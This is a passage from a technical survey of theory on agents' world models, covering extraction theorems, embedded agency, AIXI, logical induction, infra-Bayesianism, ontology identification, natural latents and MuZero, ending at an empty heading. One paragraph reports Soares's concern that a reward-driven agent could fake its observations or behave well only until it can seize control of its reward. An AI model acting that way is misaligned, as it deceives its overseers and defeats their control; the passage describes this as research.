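Real agents are usually much better at some tasks than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent without memory is less than optimal at even one goal, it cannot keep its failure rate under a fixed limit at all depths. They build a harder goal by making the agent repeat the one it falls short on, returning to its starting point each time. If the agent achieves the original goal 95% as often as the best policy would, it completes 14 repetitions less than half as often as that policy (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and 45 repetitions less than a tenth as often.

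This is consistent with the original theorem, which concerns a given depth and failure rate. But it makes the third row of the bound table look unrealistic, because an unreliable agent's failure rate will tend to approach 1 as its goals get deeper. The proof covers only agents that choose actions based on the current state and the goal, with no memory of what they have done. It also assumes that the agent pursues each repetition exactly as it would pursue the goal alone.

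Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time. For each transition they ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in N attempts and exactly r + 1. Each answer puts an upper or lower limit on P, assuming a failure rate of at most δ. If the true probability falls within all the limits, the transition passes, and the error of the estimate is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

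for any δ below 0.5. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this gives 0.044, compared with 0.075 from the original bound. With 500 attempts the original bound is the better one, at 0.024 against 0.033, because the second term here does not shrink as the attempts increase. The new bound is most useful when the failure rate is very low or there are few attempts.

The improvement is smaller than Lu and colleagues report. At n = 100, they give 0.67% for their own bound and 5.31% for the original. But their n is the number of attempts, while the n in the original formula is depth, and 100 attempts have a depth of 201. At that depth, the original bound is about 3.7%.

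A more important limitation is that the check takes the true probability as an input. It can therefore identify which parts of a known environment the agent has modelled correctly, but it cannot reveal the dynamics of an unfamiliar one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a simulator or logged data could supply the probabilities.

The demonstration used a maze with 625 cells. When a key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed testing, the agent consistently took near-optimal routes to both. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An overall success rate would have hidden this difference.

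### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first extension allows the agent to choose its actions at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This kind of test needs that limit because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two alternatives would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about its model.

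Below the limit, the observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to turn left than right. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never randomises. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the largest possible error is about 0.12, rather than 0.075.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the test goals have no deadline. After its first turn, the robot can wander at random until it enters the corridor, and it will eventually complete all ten attempts. It only has to get the first turn right, which requires information about p.

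The extension depends on stating goals in terms of the true states, so the robot may achieve a goal without ever knowing it has. If the goals were about what the robot observes, and every state looked the same to it, the robot could be optimal without any information about the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if delays were penalized.

This makes the original theorem less surprising. The goals in its proof test whether an agent can compare odds, and an agent that compares them correctly must have information about them. Ordinary deliveries rarely depend on whether something happens seven times or eight, so a robot could be excellent at deliveries and still do badly on the test.

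The theorem requires less than its statement suggests. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small set of goals, and they expect that many other sets would work. Cifuentes reduces the requirements further by analysing simpler goals that compare a run of successes with a run of failures. Each of the original goals combines many sequences. For example, seven successes in ten attempts can occur in 120 orders. The simpler goals contain two sequences each, yet for agents that do not randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original bound.

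### New goals and new environments

All these results concern an agent that pursues different goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) covers agents that must adapt when the environment itself changes. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently wide range of such changes must have learned a *causal* model, which represents what causes what in the environment. They argue that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

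The difference appears when two parts of the state change at the same moment. Suppose that whenever the robot drives past a smoke detector, there is a 10% chance that the alarm sounds and the fire doors shut in the same step. The robot can plan well with that figure, whether the alarm shuts the doors or the closing doors set off the alarm. Both mechanisms produce the same transition probabilities, so success at any number of goals in this building would not reveal which mechanism, if either, the robot's model contains.

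Now suppose that staff disconnect the alarm. The doors will stay open if the alarm was shutting them, but will still shut if they were setting off the alarm. A robot that has only the old transition probabilities cannot tell which to expect, even if every probability is exactly right. Those probabilities do include some causal information, because they describe the effects of the robot's own actions, and Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal information an agent needs for new goals.

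## Can an agent model a universe that contains it?

The extraction theorems assume that the robot's own workings never affect the transition probabilities, as if it stood outside the building. But planning uses up charge that a real robot needs to get back to the dock, and people who have seen the robot before step out of its way. A complete model of its environment would have to include the robot, and therefore the model itself. Researchers call an agent that is part of the world it models *embedded*. They usually begin with an ideal reasoner outside its world, then ask how much of its ideal reasoning is still possible when it is inside.

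### The ideal reasoner outside the world

Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. In the version in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), the environment is a program that prints one bit per turn, and the predictor assigns a probability to the next bit. The predictor starts with every possible program and gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, it removes the programs that printed something else and predicts according to the weights of those that remain.

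Suppose there were only three programs. One prints zeros forever and is 3 bits long, one alternates 0 and 1 and is 5 bits long, and one prints 0101 followed by ones and is 8 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. If the first four bits are 0101, they rule out the first program. The second has eight times the weight of the third, so the predictor gives the next bit an 8/9 chance of being 0.

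Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process generates the bits, even one that involves chance. No computer can run the full method, because some programs run forever without printing their next bit, and no general procedure can identify them all.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2000 to an agent called AIXI, which also acts. Each program now takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. At step k, with a horizon that ends at step m, AIXI chooses

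aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum gives the weight of one possible history by covering every program q that would return exactly the observations o₁…oₘ and rewards r₁…rₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ. AIXI multiplies this weight by the remaining reward in that history, adds up the results over everything it might observe, and assumes it will choose the best action at each later step. In this report's terms, the weighted programs are AIXI's world model and the rest of the formula is its planner.

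### A predictor that rules itself out

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player can affect the game only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter the player. AIXI is also more powerful than anything it models, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

A predictor can be computable and still be unable to model a world that contains it. Soares considers a version of Solomonoff induction that includes only programs shorter than l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, it runs about a million programs for up to 1,000 steps each, or up to about a billion steps per turn. A program that simulates a world containing this predictor must also carry out those steps, so it exceeds the limit of 1,000. The predictor therefore gives probability zero to every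 program that computes the predictor. Evidence cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Raising t to a billion doesn't help, since the predictor would then need up to about 10¹⁵ steps.

Soares calls the task of learning about a world that computes the learner *naturalized induction*, and argues that nobody has stated it precisely. It is unclear what it means for a program to "embed" a given agent, and so which worlds the agent should consider. It is also unclear how to weight those worlds by simplicity, or how to score an agent that can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. An agent whose goal is about the world rather than its observations must also find the things the goal refers to inside its model. Soares calls this problem ontology identification.

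His *Heating Up game* shows that an agent's own computation can matter as much as its actions. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, while action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do X takes a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot from computing.

| Heat from the agent's computation | Action | Reward |
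|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | P | 1 |
| Below the limit | X | 10 |
| Above the limit | P | 0 |
| Above the limit | X | 0 |

In Hutter's framework, an environment is a function from actions to observations and rewards. No such function can describe this game, because the same action earns different rewards depending on how the agent chose it. An agent that considers X at length and then sensibly settles for P still gets nothing. A designer could add "think for another second" to the list of actions, but AIXI would still do all its planning before choosing from that list, and the formula doesn't penalize that planning.

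Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested the most direct repair. Their "joint AIXI" treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts, instead of as inputs from outside. They prove that in a world where each observation copies the last action, there are some sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one fixes this for every computable environment that has no randomness. In the proof of failure, an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

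### When every hypothesis is false

An agent's hypotheses are *realizable* if they include the true environment with a prior probability above zero. The time-limited predictor loses realizability because it is part of the world. AIXI also loses it if its environment contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, and an environment that contains AIXI is not one of them.

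Demski and Garrabrant note one guarantee that still holds, which is that a Bayesian's predictions can never be much worse than those of any single hypothesis it considers. If a hypothesis has prior probability π, the Bayesian's total log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log(1/π). For Solomonoff induction and a program of ℓ bits, the excess is at most ℓ bits over all time, whatever the world is like. But even the best hypothesis available may be a bad one to act on.

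Suppose the short corridor is passable on half of all days, at random, and the robot reads in a log each evening whether it was passable that day. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of the corridor being passable is 0.9 or that it is 0.1, and initially considers them equally likely. Each passable day multiplies the odds on 0.9 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each blocked day divides them by 9. The odds are therefore 9^D, where D is the number of passable days minus the number of blocked ones. As before, the robot takes the short corridor if it predicts a probability above 0.8 that the corridor is passable.

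| D | Belief in 0.9 | Predicted probability | Corridor taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | long |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | long |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | long |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | short |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | short |

D behaves like the running score in a series of fair coin tosses, so it keeps returning to zero but also moves far from it. After 10,000 days it is typically about 100 from zero, and the robot then holds one of its two false hypotheses at odds of around 10⁹⁵ to 1. Later it will become just as sure of the other. When D is positive, the robot takes a corridor worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 instead of one worth 7. This happens about half the time on average, so the robot loses about 1.5 points per trip however long it learns. Throughout, its predictions are at most one bit worse in total than those of the better hypothesis, as guaranteed.

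The belief keeps swinging only because the truth lies exactly midway between the hypotheses. If the corridor were passable on 60% of days, D would drift upwards, and the robot would settle on the 0.9 hypothesis and lose 2 points on every trip. Becoming confident in a wrong hypothesis is probably a more common failure than swinging between two. Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes can also go wrong, and that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

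### Is a part too small to model the whole?

*Embedded World-Models*, a web essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to expect all embedded agents to have this problem. A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a self-model as big as the agent, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

This is wrong as a claim about descriptions. Some programs, called *quines*, print their own complete source code. A quine contains a template with a gap and an instruction to print the template with a copy of the template in the gap. A robot could use the same trick to store the full text of a program for the building, including the robot's own program. A world can also be much larger than its shortest description. For example, Conway's Game of Life is an endless grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours, but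 its rule takes only a few lines to write. Later in the same essay, MIRI accepts that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

The argument does hold for worlds that cannot be compressed. A robot with 8 bits of memory has 256 possible states, but nine doors that open and close independently have 512 possible combinations, so the robot cannot keep track of them all. It has to rely on regularities or ignore some of the doors.

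Time is a more serious limit, because an exact description helps with planning only if the agent can work out what will happen before it happens. A step-by-step simulation of the building would include the robot running the simulation, the simulated robot would be running a simulation of its own, and so on. The robot can finish before the events it is predicting only if it finds a shortcut, and some worlds may not have one.

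The remaining limit applies even with unlimited memory and time, because a prediction can change what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and make sure it is wrong. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a general version. He treats everything about a device, including its setup and its final answer, as a function of the universe's entire history, u. The answer, Y(u), is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer. If the question is whether the device will answer no, the right answer is −Y(u). A correct device would therefore need Y(u) = −Y(u), which neither value satisfies.

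Similarly, two devices may be unable to both succeed. Suppose one robot has to announce what a second robot will announce, while the second has to announce the opposite of what the first will announce. If someone can set both tasks at once, at least one robot must fail. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) concludes that a universe can contain at most one device that can be set up independently of all the others and still predict them with guaranteed accuracy. The paper jokingly calls this and a related result a "monotheism theorem".

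These results follow from the device being part of the universe it makes inferences about, and Wolpert stresses that they do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power. But they only rule out a guarantee of being right about everything, and the contradiction comes from questions about the devices' own answers. A robot can still predict its battery level, or most of its own behaviour. For ordinary planning, limits on memory and time matter far more.

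### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent that knows the rules of its world but cannot work out all their consequences needs probabilities for those consequences. Standard probability theory does not provide them, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose the robot has the exact program that schedules the building's doors, but the program takes a week to run. The robot must estimate today whether a door will be open tomorrow. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty, about what follows from rules the agent already knows, *logical uncertainty*.

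*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and improves them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the algorithm's standard of good reasoning by comparing beliefs to market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the statement. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trading strategy that risks a limited amount can earn unlimited profits from it.

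For example, suppose a reasoner considers one far-off digit of π after another and always sets a price of 50 cents on the claim that the digit is a 7. If the digits behave like random ones, a trader who sells one share in each claim will pay out a dollar about one time in ten. The trader will gain an average of 40 cents per share, so the total profit will grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents for digits it has no quicker way to predict.

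This standard implies that a logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical truths, often long before it can check the individual cases. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, in a way that avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, so it doesn't ensure that the robot's estimate for tomorrow's door will be any good.

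Logical induction also does not settle how to choose an action. Demski and Garrabrant show that self-knowledge makes this hard. If the robot is certain that it will turn left, then P(turn right) = 0, and the usual formula for the expected result of turning right divides zero by zero.

### Agents that can model each other

Reflective oracles address the case where an agent's environment contains other agents as capable as it is. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle.

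The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when it has to. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer misstates which output is more likely.

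Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build a reflective version of AIXI whose hypotheses can include other agents like itself, which restores realizability. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach underappreciated. They point out that a program can approximate such an oracle more and more closely the longer it runs, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. The approach's serious limitation, in their view, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how it would treat improvements to its own reasoning. The theory also doesn't help with the Heating Up game, because an agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to consider the heat its computation produces.

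### Planning with sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the world exactly. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a model assigns each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The environment may follow any distribution in the set and may switch between them in response to the agent's past actions. The agent values each action by its worst case over the set. A robot could then use exact probabilities for how objects move when pushed and a wide range of probabilities for what people will do.

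Realizability now requires only that the environment always stay within the sets of at least one model. In the corridor example, the robot could replace its two false hypotheses with a single model in which p lies anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The short corridor is then worth 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 in the worst case, and the long one is worth 7. The robot therefore takes the long corridor every day, which is correct if the true probability is 0.5. If the true probability were 0.9, the robot would get one point less per trip by being this cautious.

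Appel and Kosoy prove upper bounds on the regret of an agent that learns which models hold. They measure regret against the best reward that a true model guarantees, not against the best policy in the actual environment. For tasks that repeat over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, total regret grows no faster than about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per episode shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, which is a significant gap in a theory for agents smaller than their world, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows only with √T.

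*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind. In the main learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that give 1 point with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 lever also occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to this and planned for the worst.

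| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian's. An agent would have the same regret if it chose the worse lever 99 times, losing 0.4 points each time.

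The experiment shows the harm done by a poor prior, but it does not test what happens when realizability fails, because the Bayesian agent that did badly still gave the true kind of world a probability of 1%. The designers also told the infra-Bayesian agent about the trap in advance. Like the Bayesian, it could not have foreseen a danger outside all its sets. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only problems with few hypotheses and no changing state, so it could not yet plan the robot's route.

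### A world that is always bigger

The *big world hypothesis* holds that an agent's world is too large for the agent ever to learn the best policy, so it should keep adapting instead of settling on one. Researchers usually study this by limiting the agent's memory or computation. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives such a limit from the agent being part of its world. The paper's environment can run any program, and each part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a finite pattern within this environment. Because it has finitely many internal states, it must eventually repeat one, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. Making the agent larger raises this limit but does not remove it.

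They propose measuring an agent's capacity to adapt by its *interactivity*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest that prints x when given y. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent that always does the same thing scores low on interactivity because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores low, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but learnable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, that this limit rises with capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

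K is not computable in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues used prediction errors instead in their experiments. They compared the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy, and trained a policy to make the difference large. The agent observed only its own actions. Networks with only linear layers sustained interactivity and reached higher levels of it when they were deeper, while standard nonlinear networks collapsed into behaviour with no predictable structure. The researchers caution that the training method is unstable in deep networks, which may explain part of the difference.

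The finding that an agent should never stop learning depends heavily on the objective. Under the version of the objective used in the experiments, an agent whose predictor stops changing scores zero by definition. The paper also suggests that interactivity indicates an ability to learn other goals, but describes this as speculative. A delivery robot in a building that rarely changes might lose nothing by keeping its current policy, and the theorem does not show otherwise.

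## What must a model represent, and what may it leave out?

An agent smaller than its world has to leave most of the world out of its model. The delivery robot can probably ignore the colour of the carpet, but not whether a door is open. Researchers in agent foundations mostly ask what a model must contain before an agent can use it to evaluate a goal, while reinforcement learning researchers ask how much a planner's model can leave out. Their answers conflict because a model can be good enough for one goal and still lack everything another goal needs.

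### Finding the goal in the model

Soares illustrates ontology identification with an agent whose goal is to make diamond. The goal looks exact, since it can be defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Suppose the agent has learned an excellent model, a program that reproduces its observations. To score a plan, the agent has to simulate it and count the diamond in the result. But the program consists of instructions and stored numbers, none of them labeled "carbon". Two programs that make the same predictions could also store the same diamond in completely different ways.

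A more accurate physical model can make it harder for an agent to find the things its goal refers to. Atoms aren't basic objects in a quantum model, so the agent would have to recognise them as patterns in something else. Soares thinks any detailed model of a world with diamonds probably contains something roughly corresponding to atoms, but he warns that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. For example, the original goal doesn't settle whether to count an atom halfway through forming its fourth bond.

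Defining the goal in terms of observations would avoid the problem, since an agent's observations stay the same when it changes its model. AIXI does this by maximizing the rewards it receives. Soares objects that an agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces could put a photograph of them in front of its camera. People could penalize it for tampering, but a capable agent might behave well only until it found a way to take control of the reward. In his view, such an agent achieves what its designers want only if that is the easiest way to get the reward.

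### Carrying a goal over to a new model

A model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things it uses to describe the world, such as atoms, objects or people. An agent has an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new ontology in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms, the agent needs some way to translate the goal when it switches to a model based on quantum physics.

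de Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many states. It looks for a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) × U_old(s₀), summed over the old states s₀.

To find φ, the method also looks for a map ψ from old states to new ones. If the agent translates a new state with φ, predicts the effect of an action in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should predict similar sensor readings for matching states. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes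 a worse approximation of the other. The method therefore relaxes the structural matching that defines a homomorphism by allowing some mismatch.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows what would have happened if the goal had been the third cell.

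| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was cell 4 | Value if the goal was cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as it should. In the last column, the correct destination is less clear, because the old third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor these are different cells, and the method prefers the one near the right end. If the designer meant "two steps from the left", the agent would go to the wrong place. Neither model records which description the designer meant.

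de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and that both models divide time into equal steps. A further weakness is that the search always returns some map. If the new model contains nothing like the object of the old goal, the agent will still get a translated goal, and may pursue whatever happens to resemble the object most.

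People have kept most of their values through several revolutions in physics. MIRI's explanation is that everything people value exists in high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs, so a change in the low-level description leaves the values intact. This suggests giving an agent its goals at the same level. But the agent would then need to connect its high-level model with its more detailed ones, and models at different levels do not match perfectly. A contradiction between them may be a harmless result of approximation or a sign that one of them is seriously wrong. It is also unclear what should happen to values if the high-level model changes radically.

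### Why different models might share concepts

Translating goals would be easier if different learners tended to form the same concepts. There is some evidence that they do. Children learn words from a few examples, which suggests they have already picked out most of the things a word could refer to. Researchers have also found similar internal representations in different neural networks. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions that would guarantee this agreement.

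They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model uses without observing them directly. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever it is. This is guaranteed only if her variable Λ meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
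- *Redundancy*: either observation is enough to work out Λ.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so you can find it by measuring either one. Once you know the temperature, the detailed motion in one portion gives you no more information about the other. The bias of a die is not a natural latent for two single rolls, because it accounts for the connection between the rolls but can't be worked out from just one of them.

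The idea behind the proof is that Bob's variable must contain any information the two observations share, because it must also meet the mediation condition. Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation, so it is shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to follow from each of them alone.

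Suppose the robot observes two corridors whose lights are on the same switch, and counts the people in each. If the counts are unrelated, whether the lights are on is a natural latent, because the robot can tell from either corridor and nothing else connects the two. But if both corridors are crowded on busy days, no exact natural latent exists. The lights no longer explain the whole connection, and "how busy the building is" does not qualify either, because a count in one corridor gives only a rough idea of it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents do not always exist, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. Their theorem allows for small errors in both conditions.

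The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is harder to relax. In a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth gave a counterexample in which two agents make nearly identical predictions but their natural latents do not match. A commenter doubted that agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in the way the counterexample requires. A later addition to the post describes a way to construct latents that always works, but in general only to a mediocre degree. Since real agents never agree exactly, the theory does not yet guarantee that they share concepts. The similarity between today's neural networks is also weak evidence for the theory, because they learn from much the same human photographs and text.

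Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that Alice's concept is some function of Bob's variables. That function could be very hard to compute, and Alice's goal may concern something that isn't a natural latent. The theorem also assumes that Bob predicts the observations, which some successful agents don't do.

### Keeping only what affects value

A planner uses a model's predictions only to compare the values of different actions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes that a model only has to get these values right.

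The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A *value function* lists these values for all states. Planners often calculate it by starting from a guess v and repeatedly applying the *Bellman operator*:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is the action that policy π chooses in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If T̃ is the operator calculated from the model and T the one for the real environment, the model is *value equivalent* to the environment when

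T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy π in a set Π and every function v in a set V.

The designer chooses both sets, and this choice limits the possible models. Suppose, for example, that the robot drives forward and may end up at the dock, in the corridor or stuck. One function, v₁, values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, and a second, v₂, is 1 if the robot is stuck and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Dock | Corridor | Stuck | Average of v₁ | Average of v₂ |
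|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 |

If V contains only v₁, all three are equivalent, as are infinitely many others between A and B. Adding v₂ rules out all but the true one, because the two averages and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 give three equations, enough to determine the three unknown probabilities.

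The choice of policies also matters. If no policy in Π ever turns left, nothing constrains what the model predicts about turning left, so Π must include a policy that takes each action whose effects the model has to get right. With |S| states and |A| actions, a model contains |S|²|A| transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions in which a model can still vary. For 100 states, four actions and four policies, each additional function lowers this limit by 400, and it reaches zero with 100 functions. Only the true model is then left, or no model at all if the agent's class of models excludes the true one.

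A model that has to meet fewer requirements can be smaller. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models on several simple tasks, including navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when capacity was tight. A transition predictor with too little capacity has to spread it across everything it predicts, including details that don't affect the task.

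The claim that only the true model remains holds when V contains every possible function of the state. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy the same value as the environment does, under the actual reward. Many models can meet this requirement even if Π contains every policy, and any policy that is optimal in one of them is then also optimal in the real environment. If a feature of the state never affects the reward, a model can give it any behaviour without changing the plan. Grimm and colleagues give the example of an image's background.

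### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). It uses three neural networks. The first converts what the agent has observed into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes the hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third predicts the value of a hidden state and which actions a search would favour. Training compares only the predicted rewards, values and action choices with their targets, so the hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

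This was enough for superhuman play. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn a substitute for them. It also set records for average and median performance across 57 Atari games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested a version that also had to predict observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much as before, so leaving out the rest of the observations seems to have made little difference in these games.

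MuZero's model is not value equivalent to the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 80 agents trained on three simple games: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and Atari's Breakout. The experiment compared the rewards that each model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons but became less accurate over longer ones, even for the policy that had generated the training data. They were worse for sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the first two games, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate estimates of the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later, and this inaccuracy limits how much an agent can improve by planning.

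MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that its learned policy favours. In another test, He and colleagues removed this preference and estimated values from simulated play. Planning on the learned model then failed completely in two of the games, and in the third it did much worse than the same search on the true rules. The learned policy therefore keeps the search where the model is reliable, which hides the model's weaknesses during normal play.

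These results come from three small games, and He and colleagues warn against applying them to systems with other training objectives. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero's search performed about as well as a search using the real rules, even with about 100 times the thinking time used in training. But the learned policy still guided that search. The evidence suggests that a model trained on rewards and values is dependable mainly for the policies it was trained on. He and colleagues suggest that a model also trained to predict observations might generalise better from little data, because each observation gives it more to learn from.

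### Predicting the reward and nothing else

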